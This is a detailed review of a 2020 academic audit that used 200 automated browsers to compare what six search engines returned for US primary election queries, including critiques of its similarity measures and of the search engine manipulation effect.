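# Aleksandra Urman's audit of search engines during the 2020 US presidential primaries

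## Search engines, elections and what audits had measured before 2020

*The Matter of Chance* (2021), by Aleksandra Urman, Mykola Makhortykh and Roberto Ulloa, examines what six search engines showed people looking for information on the 2020 US presidential primaries. On 26 February 2020, six days before Super Tuesday, the primary day on which the most states vote, the researchers had 200 automated browsers enter the same four queries at the same times. They wanted to know how much the engines differed from one another, and whether two identical users of one engine would get the same results.

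### Auditing a search engine from outside

In an algorithm audit, researchers study a system from outside by feeding it inputs and recording its outputs. They have few other ways to study search engines, because the companies do not publish their ranking code or a record of which results they showed to whom.

Urman and colleagues group the earlier political audits by how researchers collected the search results. Some researchers typed in the queries themselves or collected results from volunteers. Volunteers have real habits and search histories, but Ulloa, Makhortykh and Urman (2021) point out in *Scaling up Search Engine Audits* that a researcher has to find a varied group of people willing to be tracked on the web, and cannot easily make them all search at the same moment. Other teams used virtual agents, which are automated browsers that search, scroll and click as a user would and save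 the pages they receive. A researcher can duplicate an agent, synchronize it with others and change one thing about it at a time, but it lacks a person's years of accumulated data. A few studies combined the two methods, using volunteers to collect real results and agents to provide a comparison.

Agents also let researchers search under default conditions, meaning without an account, a search history or stored cookies (small files that let a website recognize a returning browser). The engine then has little information for personalizing results, though it can still infer a rough location from the internet address.

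### Why ranking seemed to matter in elections

People read search results from the top and seldom read far down. One analysis of about 300 million clicks found that 91.5% were on the first page and 32.5% on the first result. The psychologist Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson cited those figures in a 2015 paper reporting five experiments on what they named the search engine manipulation effect. *America's Digital Shield*, Epstein's (2023) testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, reprints the paper.

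In the first three experiments, Californians read short biographies of Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the rivals in Australia's 2010 election, and chose one. They then spent up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine and chose again. Everyone had access to the same 30 real results, shown six at a time, and only the order differed. Three independent observers had rated the web pages. The group steered toward Gillard got a list that ran from the web page most favourable to her, through weaker and neutral ones, to the one most favourable to Abbott. The group steered toward Abbott got the reverse order, and a control group got a list that favoured neither. Epstein and Robertson disguised the slant in the second experiment by swapping the 4th and 27th results, and in the third by swapping the 3rd and 28th.

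Their main measure was "vote manipulation power", the percentage growth in support for the promoted candidate within the slanted groups. It equals (x′ − x)/x, where x is the number of people in those groups who preferred that candidate before searching and x′ is the number afterwards. The table also shows the net gain as a share of everyone in the slanted groups, a simpler figure calculated from the paper's vote counts.

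| Experiment | Participants | Vote manipulation power | Net gain as share of slanted groups | Showed no awareness of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. San Diego, no disguise | 102 | 48.4% | 22.1% | 75% |
| 2. San Diego, 4th and 27th swapped | 102 | 63.3% | 27.9% | 85% |
| 3. San Diego, 3rd and 28th swapped | 102 | 36.7% | 16.2% | 100% |
| 4. Online, all 50 US states, 3rd and 28th swapped | 2,100 | 37.1% | 18.6% | 91.4% |
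| 5. India, 2014 general election | 2,150 | 10.6% | 3.6% | 99.5% |

The Indian experiment is the most realistic of the five. Its participants were undecided voters in the middle of a real campaign who knew the three candidates well, and the effect on them was far smaller. Epstein and Robertson still thought 20% should be fairly easy to reach in real elections, partly because the Indian figure rises to 19.8% without the 56 people who moved against the slant. They reasoned that a company with detailed profiles would not show such people a slanted list. But excluding participants because of how they responded favors a higher estimate. Epstein and Robertson also conceded that the effect might be short-lived.

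The computer scientist Katharina Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, objected that the measure adds up the gains of rival candidates, although no real manipulator would promote both. The 48.4% from the first experiment combines a gain of 14 votes for Gillard in the group steered toward her with a gain of one vote for Abbott in his. In India the promoted candidate gained between 2% and 4% of the group, depending on the candidate. Zweig also complained that the analysis made too little use of the control groups, and the counts support her. In the second experiment, Gillard gained eight votes among people who saw a balanced list and eleven in the group steered toward her.

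Zweig is right that vote manipulation power does not give the proportion of undecided voters whom a ranking can sway, which is how Epstein and Robertson describe it at one point. Her objection has less force against the formula they built on it. They multiply the share of voters who are online, the share of those who are undecided, and the vote manipulation power to estimate the largest winning margin that a slanted ranking could overturn. This works in a two-candidate race with evenly split undecided voters, because each vote that switches sides changes the margin by two. With three candidates the measure is hard to interpret, and Zweig constructs a case in which it exceeds 100%.

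The often-repeated figure of 80% has much weaker support because it describes only one subgroup, moderate Republicans in the fourth experiment (Zweig mistakenly places it in India). Dividing a sample into enough subgroups will produce an extreme result in at least one of them.

Later experiments reproduced the effect, though Epstein was involved in the closest replications. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) used the 2015 British election and found an effect of 39.0%. A warning banner reduced it to 22.1% and more detailed warnings to 13.8%, but only a list that alternated between the candidates removed it. In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) reported effects of 25.0% for artificial intelligence, 30.9% for fracking and 17.8% for the origins of homosexuality.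 They had collected the data for the first two topics in March 2016.

A preregistered study by Draws, Tintarev and colleagues, *This Is Not What We Ordered* (2021), complicates the explanation. Participants saw ten results on a debated question, such as whether zoos should exist, with equally many results for each side, ranked with one of three degrees of slant. Most participants changed their attitude somewhat, but the degree of slant made no difference. In Epstein and Robertson's undisguised list, by contrast, all six results on the first page favoured the same candidate. Perhaps ranking changes opinions mainly by affecting which pages people read. A behavioural experiment in *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) is consistent with this, since the slant of a ranking predicted shifts in opinion only where participants clicked through to an article.

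By 2019, American conservatives were citing Epstein as evidence that Google worked against them. In the Los Angeles Times article *This psychologist claims Google search results unfairly steer voters to the left* (2019), Ramesh Srinivasan, an information scholar at UCLA, said that this charge did not convince him but that the larger issue was extremely important. An experiment on a mock search engine cannot settle the charge, because that requires examining what the real engines show.

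### The audits

Much of the early auditing investigated the "filter bubble", the activist Eli Pariser's term for what happens when a search engine shows people only what it predicts they want. In 2013, Anikó Hannák and colleagues published the study that set the method for these audits. Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) extended the method from Google to Bing and DuckDuckGo in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*.

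Two people can get different search results for reasons unrelated to who they are. A search company constantly updates its index, its data centres can be out of sync, and it runs trials that alter some users' results. To separate this noise from personalization, Hannák and colleagues recruited 200 Google users and 100 Bing users. Each time one of them ran a query, two scripts logged in to fresh accounts and ran the same query in parallel. The researchers treated differences between the two scripts' results as noise, and counted a real user's results as personalized only to the extent that they differed by more than this noise. Personalization affected 11.7% of results on Google and 15.8% on Bing. It was more common toward the bottom of the page, and political queries were among the most affected.

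To find the cause, the researchers built artificial accounts that differed in one trait at a time. They duplicated one account in each experiment as a control. Search results differed measurably with login status and the location of the internet address, but not with age, gender, browser or search history.

The political audits that followed had mixed results; the summaries here come from Urman and colleagues. In one 2018 study, Robertson and his co-authors gathered Google results from volunteers and found no evidence of filter bubbles. In another that year, he and others used a similar method and found significant differences in personalized results related to the 2016 presidential election.

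Juhi Kulshrestha and colleagues studied political slant in search results. *Quantifying Search Bias* (2017) covered political searches on social media, and in 2019 they reported on Google during the 2016 primaries, using a single virtual agent. Results for "Donald Trump" leaned slightly conservative and results for "Hillary Clinton" slightly liberal. Daniel Trielli and Nicholas Diakopoulos (2019) also used a single agent, giving it queries typical of Democrats and of Republicans to test whether a searcher's politics could bias what Google returned.

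Two German studies examined which sources appear in search results. Julian Unkel and Mario Haim (2019) simulated five kinds of information seeker before the 2017 federal election and found that general news sites and pages controlled by the parties dominated Google's results. Miriam Steiner and colleagues (2020) entered politically charged queries by hand into five search engines. They found some diversity even among the top results, depending on the query, and generally more further down the list.

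In nearly all of this work, the researchers chose the queries. Mustafaraj, Lurie and Devine objected to this practice in *The Case for Voter-Centered Audits of Search Engines During Political Elections*, a conference paper of January 2020. They had asked Americans what they searched for, or would search for, before the 2018 midterm elections. The 392 eligible voters whose answers they kept supplied 2,526 phrases, 84% of which occurred only once. People asked about candidates' positions and parties and where to vote, and some typed loaded questions such as "are the elections rigged". These phrases had almost no overlap with the slanted ones that an earlier audit had taken from politicians' speeches. A month later, Urman and colleagues used only candidates' names as queries, reasoning that these would retrieve the least biased results.

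Mustafaraj and colleagues also recall a journalist who searched Google for "final vote count 2016" a week after that year's election. The top result was a conspiracy blog's false report that Trump had won the popular vote. Google did not say how many other people saw that page at the top, and the audits of the time had no good way to find out.

### What one agent cannot show

Most of these studies covered only Google, a reasonable choice given its roughly 90% share of the world market. But Baidu led in China, and Yandex had about half of the Russian market. A study of one engine also cannot show whether the choice of engine matters.

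The other omission is harder to see. Ulloa and colleagues separate two reasons why search results differ. Personalization means differences based on information the engine has about the user, such as location or browsing history. Randomization means differences that remain between identical users searching at the same time. It covers any cause, deliberate or not, including data centres that are out of sync.

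A lone agent cannot detect randomization. If it finds a slight conservative lean, an identical agent searching at the same moment might have found none, and repeating the search the next day mixes chance with changes to the index. Adding a control account is better, and Hannák and colleagues had many pairs of controls to estimate average noise. In a week-long pilot on Google, two matching browsers got almost exactly the same sets of results, with an average overlap of 0.998 where 1 means identical, although the order varied more. But the team measured noise in order to subtract it. They also sent all their queries to a fixed server address to remove differences between data centres. Ordinary users don't take that precaution, so the results may understate the variation the public saw.

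A single pair of identical users also cannot show how results are distributed across many users. If two agents get different pages, the same might be true for half of all users or for only one in fifty. Urman and colleagues also doubted that noise affects all identical users equally. The only academic evidence they could cite on the extent of noise was a 2020 study led by Makhortykh, in which several identical agents searched for "coronavirus" at the same moment and got significantly different results. No one had yet run this kind of test on election searches.

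## How the February 2020 audit was run and how it compared results

To test whether identical users get identical results, Urman and colleagues rented 100 virtual machines, which are simulated computers running in a data centre, from Amazon's cloud service. All were in Frankfurt and were copies of one template, with the same operating system, browser versions and memory. Each machine had one copy of Firefox and one of Chrome, and each browser counted as an agent, for a total of 200 agents.

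### The agents and their routine

The researchers installed two extensions, a bot and a tracker, in every browser. The bot ran the searches, and the tracker recorded the time and sent the full code of every page to a storage server. Ulloa and colleagues recommend saving whole pages because search engines change their layouts without notice, and a program that saves only a preset part of the page may miss the results.

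The researchers split the bots almost equally among Google, Bing, Yahoo, DuckDuckGo, Baidu and Yandex, the six most popular search engines worldwide at the time. For each query, a bot opened its engine's home page, typed the query and clicked the search button. It then scrolled through the results, moving to further pages if needed, until it had at least 50. This took less than three minutes. The bot then cleared the browser's data. All the bots started a new query together every seven minutes, which kept slow ones from falling out of step with the others.

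A few browsers crashed for lack of memory, but 192 agents completed the task, 15 to 17 for each combination of browser and engine. Yandex also blocked some agents as suspected bots during the "us elections" query, leaving 6 of 16 Firefox agents and 13 of 16 Chrome agents. The six Firefox agents form only 15 pairs, compared with 120 for all sixteen, so the Yandex figures for that query are based on much less data.

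The researchers then extracted the web addresses of the results from the saved pages, removed advertisements, and compared the lists each pair of agents received. They compared full addresses, so two articles from the same newspaper counted as different results.

### The first version of the bot

The bot was new, and the audit was its first large-scale use. Ulloa and colleagues later described the limits of version 1.0 in a history of the software. That version deleted cookies and stored data from within the search page, but browser security rules let a page remove only its own data, so anything stored under another web address remained. The researchers knew of a more thorough method, but it would also have erased the code they had entered by hand to identify each tracker to the storage server. The leftover data probably mattered little, since each bot visited only its own engine's pages.

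The two papers disagree about cookie consent. Urman and colleagues write that no engine forced users to accept or reject its cookie policy, and that no agent accepted one. Ulloa and colleagues write that Yahoo blocked the search window until the user accepted, so version 1.0 accepted Yahoo's agreement. The second account is more likely to be right because it is more specific and includes a technical reason. All the Yahoo agents would have done the same thing, so the disagreement does not affect comparisons among them.

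A more important limit is that each bot used the same engine throughout. Each engine therefore received requests from its own fixed set of IP addresses, so differences between engines could in principle come from the addresses. Ulloa and colleagues now advise researchers to rotate bots among engines, which also reduces the number of requests each engine receives from one address.

The election queries were a small part of a longer run. The history describes a collection of 120 queries with the same 200 agents and six engines, but dates it 27 February, a day later than the article does. At seven minutes each, 120 queries take 14 hours, so the run may have continued past midnight. Its length also weakens the assumption that each search came from a user with no search history. The bots cleared their browsers, but an engine could still detect that the same address had been sending a query every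 seven minutes. Yandex evidently tracked this, since it limits the number of requests from a single address.

### Why Frankfurt, and why bare names

Urman and colleagues ran the audit from Frankfurt rather than the United States. Republicans and Democrats are unevenly spread across the United States, so a search engine that adapts its results to the user's location might have given politically skewed results in any single state. The researchers could have addressed this by using one Republican and one Democratic region, but they could afford only one region, and Amazon had no data centres in Republican-leaning states at the time. They chose Frankfurt because many international companies have a base there and much of the population speaks English.

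Searching from Frankfurt avoids a partisan tilt, but hardly any American voter would have seen the results. Agents on one engine all searched from the same city, so location cannot easily explain why their results differed. Location could affect a comparison of Google with Yahoo if one of them adapts its results more strongly to a German address. It matters most for claims about which sources Americans saw. Ulloa and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Kliman-Silver and co-authors in which differences between search results grew with the distance between the searchers, so results collected in Frankfurt may differ from those shown in the United States.

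Urman and colleagues searched for the names of Joe Biden and Bernie Sanders, the main contenders for the Democratic nomination, and Donald Trump, the sitting president. They used the names alone to keep the results as unbiased as possible, and added "us elections" to cover the contest without favouring a candidate. Bare names are a reasonable choice for comparing engines because their wording doesn't favour any particular answer, although voters often type something longer and more loaded, as Mustafaraj and colleagues had just shown.

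The researchers used the same query text for every engine, although the engines may interpret queries of several words differently. The researchers accepted this because they wanted to know what a user would get from each engine. They left how each engine processes a query to later work.

### What could still differ between identical agents

The audit kept time, location, software and browsing history the same, which removed the usual explanations for different results. Hannák and colleagues had subtracted any remaining variation, but this audit made it one of the main things to measure, using about 16 agents in each group.

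The machines still differed in their internet addresses, although all the addresses came from the same range. Urman and colleagues thought this should not affect location-based personalization, but acknowledged it as a limitation. An engine might use the address to send a request to a particular data centre or to assign a visitor to a trial of a new ranking. Both would count as randomization under the paper's broad definition, but an agent assigned in this way might get the same list every time. Most people would not describe such a stable difference between users as chance.

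The agents entered each query only once, so the audit cannot show whether two agents with different results would have received each other's lists an hour later, or whether an engine was partway through an update when they searched. Repeating the searches would have helped to separate these possibilities.

### Two measures of similarity

Urman and colleagues compared each pair of result lists using the Jaccard index, which is the number of results the lists share divided by the number of distinct results across the two lists. They calculated it for the full lists and again for the top ten results. If two agents each receive ten results and nine are the same, there are eleven distinct results, so the index is 9/11, or 0.82. If only five are the same, the index is 5/15, or 0.33, so it falls faster than the share of common results.

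The Jaccard index ignores order. Two agents can get the same ten pages, one with a candidate's own website at the top and the other with a critical news story there, and still score 1. For this reason the researchers also used rank-biased overlap (RBO), which Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, designed for ranked lists that continue beyond the part anyone has collected. The formula is

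RBO = (1 − p) × Σ p^(d−1) × A_d

where the sum runs over every depth d, starting at 1. To find the agreement A_d, take the top d results from each list, count how many appear in both, and divide by d. RBO is a weighted average of these agreements, in which each depth gets p times the weight of the one before.

The researcher chooses p, a number between 0 and 1. It represents the probability that an imagined reader, comparing the two lists from the top down, continues after each rank. Urman and colleagues used p = 0.8 and p = 0.95. Corsi and Urbano (2024) explain in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* that these values correspond to readers who compare 5 and 20 results on average.

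Two infinite lists that differ only in the order of their top two results have nothing in common at depth 1, so A_1 is 0. They agree completely at every greater depth, so the score loses only the weight of the first depth, 1 − p, and equals p. The swap therefore lowers the score by 0.20 on the stricter measure and by 0.05 on the other. The table gives this case and three others, calculated from the definitions.

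| Difference between two otherwise identical endless lists | Jaccard, top ten | RBO, p = 0.8 | RBO, p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second results swapped | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Ninth and tenth results swapped | 1.00 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| A different page in first place | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| A different page in tenth place | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The last two rows have the same Jaccard index, but most users would notice the first change and few would notice the second. A low RBO at p = 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean that two agents saw different pages, because shuffling a few pages at the top can produce one.

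The article appears to misdefine RBO. It defines A_d as the Jaccard similarity of the top d results, whereas the original definition, as restated by Corsi and Urbano, divides the overlap by the depth. When two lists share nine of their top ten results, A_d is 0.90 under the original definition and 0.82 under the article's. The error may be only in the wording, but if the researchers calculated RBO this way, their scores are somewhat too low wherever the lists contain different pages. For example, two lists that differ only in first place would score 0.49 instead of 0.60 at p = 0.8.

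RBO is defined for lists that go on forever, but the agents collected about 50 results. If the calculation stops after n results, even identical lists can score no more than 1 − p^n. For 50 results, that ceiling is almost 1 at p = 0.8 but only 0.92 at p = 0.95. For 30 results, the ceiling at p = 0.95 is 0.79. The usual remedy is to extrapolate by assuming that the agreement seen so far continues through the unseen part.

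Urman and colleagues do not mention extrapolating, and some numbers in their supplement suggest they may not have. For "joe biden" on Yahoo in Chrome, the estimated average Jaccard index is 1.00, both overall and in the top ten, but the average RBO at p = 0.95 is 0.79. Reordering among the lower results could also reduce the score, so this isn't conclusive, but some of the gap between such a score and 1 may not be due to randomization.

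### The statistical models

Averages alone do not show whether a difference between two engines or browsers could be due to chance, and the comparisons are not independent. If one of 16 agents receives an unusual list of results, all 15 of its comparisons with the other agents will show low similarity. An ordinary significance test would count that one anomaly as 15 separate pieces of evidence.

The researchers therefore used linear mixed-effects models, which estimate the effect of the engine or browser while accounting for the fact that some agents' results are generally more typical than others'. The models also account for differences between pairs of machines, because each machine hosts two agents and the same two machines can appear in several comparisons.

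In the supplement, the browser test for each candidate's name uses 2,258 comparisons. This is exactly the number of same-engine pairs made up of two Chrome agents (721) or of one Chrome and one Firefox agent (1,537), so the test compares Chrome pairs with mixed pairs and leaves out pairs of two Firefox agents. A significant result means that switching one agent in a Chrome pair to Firefox changes how similar the lists are. The test does not directly measure whether Firefox gives steadier results than Chrome.

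The model that compares the three candidates seems to include each comparison twice. It contains 8,658 observations from 1,443 pairs of agents, or six per pair, although three queries should produce three. This duplication makes the estimates look about 1.4 times as precise as they are. The differences between candidates in the supplement are large enough relative to their errors to hold after correcting for this. A separate section of the supplement, which should contain a different analysis of the candidates, repeats the same output.

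### Sorting the sources

Similarity scores do not show what kinds of pages the agents received, so the researchers also classified the sources. For each candidate and engine, they took the 20 most frequent results and assigned each website to one of eleven types: legacy media such as the New York Times, alternative media (partisan outlets that began online), infotainment, news aggregators, social media, reference works, government, campaign sites, fact-checkers, think tanks and academic sites, and commerce. They used a separate label for pages that had disappeared by the time of coding.

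One author did the coding, the other two checked it, and they settled disagreements by discussion. This is sensible for fairly obvious categories, though people who check someone else's labels are likely to agree more often than people who code independently. The categories are based on the publisher, not on what the page says about the candidate, so a newspaper's endorsement of Biden and its investigation of him would both count as legacy media. Because the researchers pooled the most frequent results from many agents, the source types reflect an engine's typical output and show little of how it varied between users.

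### The coronavirus study

The first publication from this set-up was *How search engines disseminate information about COVID-19 and why they should do better* (Makhortykh, Urman and Ulloa, 2020), which came out in May. It covered the results for "coronavirus" in English, Russian and Chinese, which the agents had entered during the same run of searches, two weeks before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic.

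Most pairs of engines had less than 25% similarity on every measure. The exception was DuckDuckGo and Yahoo, which shared almost half of their results. Google and DuckDuckGo shared almost none. The types of source also differed. Health organizations supplied nearly half of Bing's 20 most frequent English results but less than a quarter of Google's, Yahoo's or Yandex's. Google favoured government pages, including those of city councils, and Yandex's top results included coronavirusleaks.com.

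The variation between identical agents differed by engine. On Google, and to a lesser extent Bing, the top ten results were fairly stable and the variation came further down. Yahoo and Baidu returned much the same pages in an inconsistent order. DuckDuckGo returned a stable set of pages in Chrome but heavily shuffled their order, contrary to the expectation that it would be more uniform because it does not use personal data to tailor results. Query language made little difference to the variation, except that Google's results varied more in Russian and Chinese than in English.

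Makhortykh and colleagues suggested that engines might shuffle results to give more sources visibility, or to test which order satisfies users and earns more from advertising. They expected such testing to be heaviest on new topics, where an engine has little past user behaviour to learn from. Results for "coronavirus" were more volatile than results for "US elections" and other established topics. But an engine would produce the same pattern if it were adding new pages about a fast-moving story and some of its data centres updated slightly later than others.

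Makhortykh and colleagues suggested that users should be able to opt out of randomization as well as personalization, and asked whether search engines should suspend randomization during public emergencies. The case for suspending it depends on why results differ, which is uncertain. If the differences come from deliberate experiments, a company could stop the experiments fairly easily, and there is a good case for doing so when people need reliable health information. If they come from updates spreading unevenly through a large system, making everyone's results match might require holding back new information until every data centre had it, which in an emergency could do more harm than the inconsistency. The researchers also wanted search companies to provide tools for outside audits, which would help to establish which explanation is right.

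## What the audit found about engines, chance and candidates

For the query "us elections", Urman and colleagues calculated 120 average similarities, one for each combination of 15 pairs of engines, four measures and two browsers. All but five were below 0.35. Two top-ten lists score 0.35 on the Jaccard index when they share about five pages, and no pair of engines averaged more than that in the top ten.

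### Differences between engines

The supplement gives an average score for each pair of engines. Google and Bing, the two most popular engines in the United States, scored 0.13 on the Jaccard index for their full lists, so they shared about 11 of 50 pages. They shared about two of their top ten, while Google and DuckDuckGo shared between one and two. These counts, like the ones below, are approximate because they are converted from average scores.

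Yahoo and DuckDuckGo were the most similar engines, with an index of 0.49 for the full lists. The article describes this as sharing just under half of all results, which is true of the two lists combined. About two-thirds of each engine's list, or 33 pages out of 50, also appeared in the other's. Their top tens had fewer than five pages in common.

A third of the 120 scores involve Baidu, whose results for this English query had almost nothing in common with any other engine's. Including Baidu could make the engines look more different than they were for a typical American. But without it, 75 of the remaining 80 scores are still below 0.35, so the overall finding doesn't depend on Baidu.

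Urman and colleagues' conclusion that users of different engines get fundamentally different sets of information is only partly right for Google and Bing. The researchers reported slightly larger differences for the candidates' names, but these two engines' top results were more alike for the candidates than for "us elections". Their similarity measured by RBO at p = 0.8, which puts most weight on the first few results, was 0.09 for "us elections", 0.36 for Sanders, 0.43 for Trump and 0.59 for Biden. Google and Bing shared only about three of their top ten pages for Biden, so the shared pages must have been near the top to produce a score that high, and the first result was probably the same on both.

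### Six engines, four indexes

Yahoo and DuckDuckGo were probably similar because both depended on Microsoft. Verizon Media (2021), Yahoo's owner in 2020, stated that Bing controlled Yahoo Search's crawling, index, algorithm and presentation of results. In *Appendix I* (2020), a study of search quality, the UK Competition and Markets Authority found that only Google and Bing maintained large English-language indexes, and it listed DuckDuckGo among the engines that used Bing's results. DuckDuckGo wrote in its *White Paper on search* (2021) that it obtained some of its results from other companies. It says on a help page that most of its ordinary links come from Bing and that it sometimes applies its own ranking signals. An older copy of its help pages lists both Bing and Yahoo's parent company as suppliers, so some of its links may have come through Yahoo.

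The audit covered six services but only about four independent indexes: Google's, Bing's, Baidu's and Yandex's. *Googling the Big Lie* (De León, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2024), a later study that shares three authors with the audit, left Yahoo out because it often uses the same underlying algorithm as the larger engines.

Yahoo's and DuckDuckGo's results did not resemble Bing's, so the two engines were not simply passing Bing's results on. Yahoo and Bing shared about 15 of 50 pages for "us elections", 11 for Sanders, 8 for Biden and fewer than 2 for Trump. For Trump, DuckDuckGo shared only 2 or 3 pages with Bing but about 36 with Yahoo.

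Localization may explain this. According to a Google document cited in *Appendix I*, Bing adapted results to the user's location even when the query did not mention a place, and DuckDuckGo did not. DuckDuckGo disputed this, saying it used an approximate location based on the user's internet address. All the agents were in Frankfurt, and a candidate's name, unlike "us elections", does not suggest that the searcher reads English. If Bing added German pages to its own results but not to those it sent its partners, the overlap would shrink most for the names, as it did. Localization does not explain why the overlap shrank so much more for Trump than for Biden, and confirming its role would require checking the language of the pages. If this explanation is right, Bing's and Yahoo's results may have been considerably more alike for a voter in the United States.

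### Differences between identical users

The table shows how similar the results for "us elections" were for two Chrome agents using the same engine, according to the models in the supplement.

| Engine | Jaccard, full list | Jaccard, top ten | Pages shared in top ten | RBO, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 0.97 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 0.96 |
| Google | 0.93 | 0.93 | 9.7 | 0.79 |
| Baidu | 0.94 | 0.89 | 9.4 | 0.93 |
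| Bing | 0.83 | 0.86 | 9.2 | 0.91 |
| Yandex | 0.77 | 0.62 | 7.7 | 0.70 |
| DuckDuckGo | 0.89 | 0.51 | 6.7 | 0.42 |

On Google, chance made little difference to which pages appeared in the top ten. It affected their order more, since an RBO of 0.79 is about the score for two lists that differ only in the order of their first two results. DuckDuckGo's results varied far more. Two of its users shared about 47 of 50 pages overall but fewer than 7 of the top ten, so the engine was mostly reordering the same pages.

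These averages do not show how the variation was spread across agents. Google's 0.79 could mean that every pair of agents saw slightly different lists, or that most agents saw one list and a few saw a very different one. In the model for the top-ten scores, about three-quarters of the variation that engine and browser leave unexplained comes from individual agents whose lists were unusually similar to or different from those of other agents. Some agents evidently received lists unlike the others, but the model pools all six engines, so it cannot show whether this happened on Google.

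Urman and colleagues also found that DuckDuckGo's results were more consistent in Firefox than in Chrome, and suggested that its algorithm takes the browser into account. They considered this a problem because a person's browser has nothing to do with what they want to know. In the supplement, a Chrome agent and a Firefox agent shared 7.8 of their top ten results, compared with 6.7 for two Chrome agents. One would expect this if Firefox users got a fairly steady order and Chrome users got variations on it.

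The article is less reliable on the other browser effects because its models use Baidu as their reference point. The test for DuckDuckGo therefore measures whether its browser gap differs from Baidu's, not whether it has one. For "us elections", the article reports a significant gap only on DuckDuckGo, but Baidu had one too. Two Chrome agents on Baidu shared an average of 9.4 of their top ten results, while a Chrome agent and a Firefox agent shared 8.5. For "donald trump", the article lists no browser effects, but DuckDuckGo's gap in the top ten is about three times its standard error when measured against zero. The DuckDuckGo finding is therefore more consistent across queries than the article suggests.

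### Differences between candidates

Searches for Trump produced the least stable top results. The table gives averages for pairs of agents using the same engine, with separate figures for Google in Chrome.

| | Trump | Sanders | Biden |
|---|---|---|---|
| All engines: Jaccard, full list | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| All engines: Jaccard, top ten | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| All engines: RBO, p = 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
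| Google: pages shared in top ten | 8.7 | 9.2 | 9.8 |
| Google: RBO, p = 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

The full lists of results for Trump were slightly more stable than those for the other candidates, but by less than one page in 50. The difference in the order of the top results is large enough to notice, especially on Google. Two people searching for Biden there would have seen almost the same list, while two people searching for Trump would usually have seen top tens in a different order, each with at least one page the other lacked.

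Urman and colleagues write that the differences between candidates depend on the engine, and the supplement's separate models for each query support this. On Yahoo in Chrome, for example, every agent that searched for a given candidate got the same top ten pages.

Six of the supplement's 36 distinct models did not converge, meaning the fitting procedure stopped without fully settling on the best estimates. Four narrowly missed the required tolerance. The other two missed it by more, but both compare different engines, and the differences between engines are too large for a small error to matter. None of the six models compares the candidates.

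A bigger weakness is that the candidate comparison consists of three queries, each entered once. Trump was the sitting president and probably generated more news than the other two candidates, so his top results, like those for "coronavirus", may have been changing faster that day. The data contain no evidence that any engine treated Trump differently because of his politics.

### Which sources the engines favoured

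News organizations such as the New York Times supplied most of Google's frequent results for all three candidates. They were also common on Bing, but less so on the other four engines. Google's 20 most frequent results included the campaign websites of Trump and Biden but not that of Sanders. Urman and colleagues note that campaign websites were rarer on Google than in the 2016 primaries, when they made up almost a quarter of the top ten results, according to Kulshrestha and colleagues. The comparison is weak because a candidate's website often ranks near the top, so it takes up a larger share of ten results than of twenty, and because the 2020 agents were searching from Frankfurt. Urman and colleagues also wanted a study over a longer period before drawing conclusions.

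The most striking result was on Yahoo, where about 40% of the 20 most frequent results for Sanders led to sites connected with his campaign, compared with 10% for Biden and 5% for Trump. Urman and colleagues called this a potential pro-Sanders bias, but stressed that they could not tell from a single snapshot whether it lasted.

Differences between agents don't explain why Yahoo showed so many Sanders campaign pages, since every Chrome agent on Yahoo received the same top ten pages for him. But the researchers counted individual pages, so a campaign that published many well-linked pages could fill several places without any engine preferring its candidate. It is also unclear who would have favored Sanders. If Bing controlled Yahoo's ranking, as Verizon Media stated, any deliberate bias would have had to come from Microsoft, yet Urman and colleagues found far fewer Sanders campaign pages on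 Bing.

Urman and colleagues also mention that Yandex seemed to favour sources critical of Biden. They may be right, but they categorised sources only by type of publisher, so the claim is based on their impression of the sources and is much weaker evidence than the counts for Yahoo.

### Why identical users saw different results

Urman and colleagues thought the variation most likely arose because engines constantly update their results to show the most relevant pages. But the agents searched at the same moment, so updates can explain the differences only if they reached some of a company's servers before others.

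Another possible cause is an A/B test, in which a company gives different users different versions of a service. DuckDuckGo told the UK Competition and Markets Authority that it ran such tests anonymously, and that more searches made them easier to run. Nobody outside the company knows whether it was running one on these queries. De León and colleagues later described randomization as reshuffling that happens, for instance, during A/B testing, and cited the 2020 audit for this, although the audit had not established that A/B testing was a cause.

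Each agent entered each query only once, so the audit cannot distinguish these causes from each other or from an engine shuffling its results on every request.

DuckDuckGo showed nearly the same pages in different orders, and the order varied more in Chrome than in Firefox. An experiment or a ranking that depended on the browser would explain this a little better than a delayed update, which would tend to add or remove pages and should affect both browsers about equally. For the other engines, uneven updates are at least as plausible an explanation.

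### Whether chance creates an unfair difference

Urman and colleagues argue that randomization creates information inequality, because two people who search in exactly the same way can receive different information and have no way to know it. They think this conflicts with the trust people place in search results and could leave part of the public less informed, or misinformed, about important events. They consider differences between engines less pressing in the United States, where Google dominates, than in countries such as Japan, South Korea and Russia, where several engines compete.

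Urman and her colleagues acknowledge that randomization is not necessarily bad, since it can help search engines keep their rankings up to date and expose people to a wider range of sources.

The audit did not show that some users were worse informed than others, as the inequality argument requires. Different web addresses may carry much the same information, as when two newspapers report the same speech. To test for such a difference, the researchers would have had to compare the accuracy or completeness of the lists that agents on the same engine received. The source categories are not enough for this comparison, because they cover only each engine's most frequent results, which would leave out a misleading page that only a few agents received.

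Showing everyone the same results isn't always better than randomizing them. Google once ranked a false report first for "final vote count 2016". A perfectly consistent engine would have shown that report first to everyone who typed the query, while random variation would have shown some of them a different result first. Consistency is clearly preferable only when the shared ranking is good, and a company that is still testing its ranking may not know whether it is.

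### Tilted rankings and random ones

Urman and colleagues argue that even small differences within an engine matter, citing Epstein and Robertson's finding that the order of results can shift undecided voters by 20% or more. But in those experiments, everyone in a group saw a list slanted toward the same candidate. Random variation may instead slightly favor Biden in one voter's results and Trump in the next voter's.

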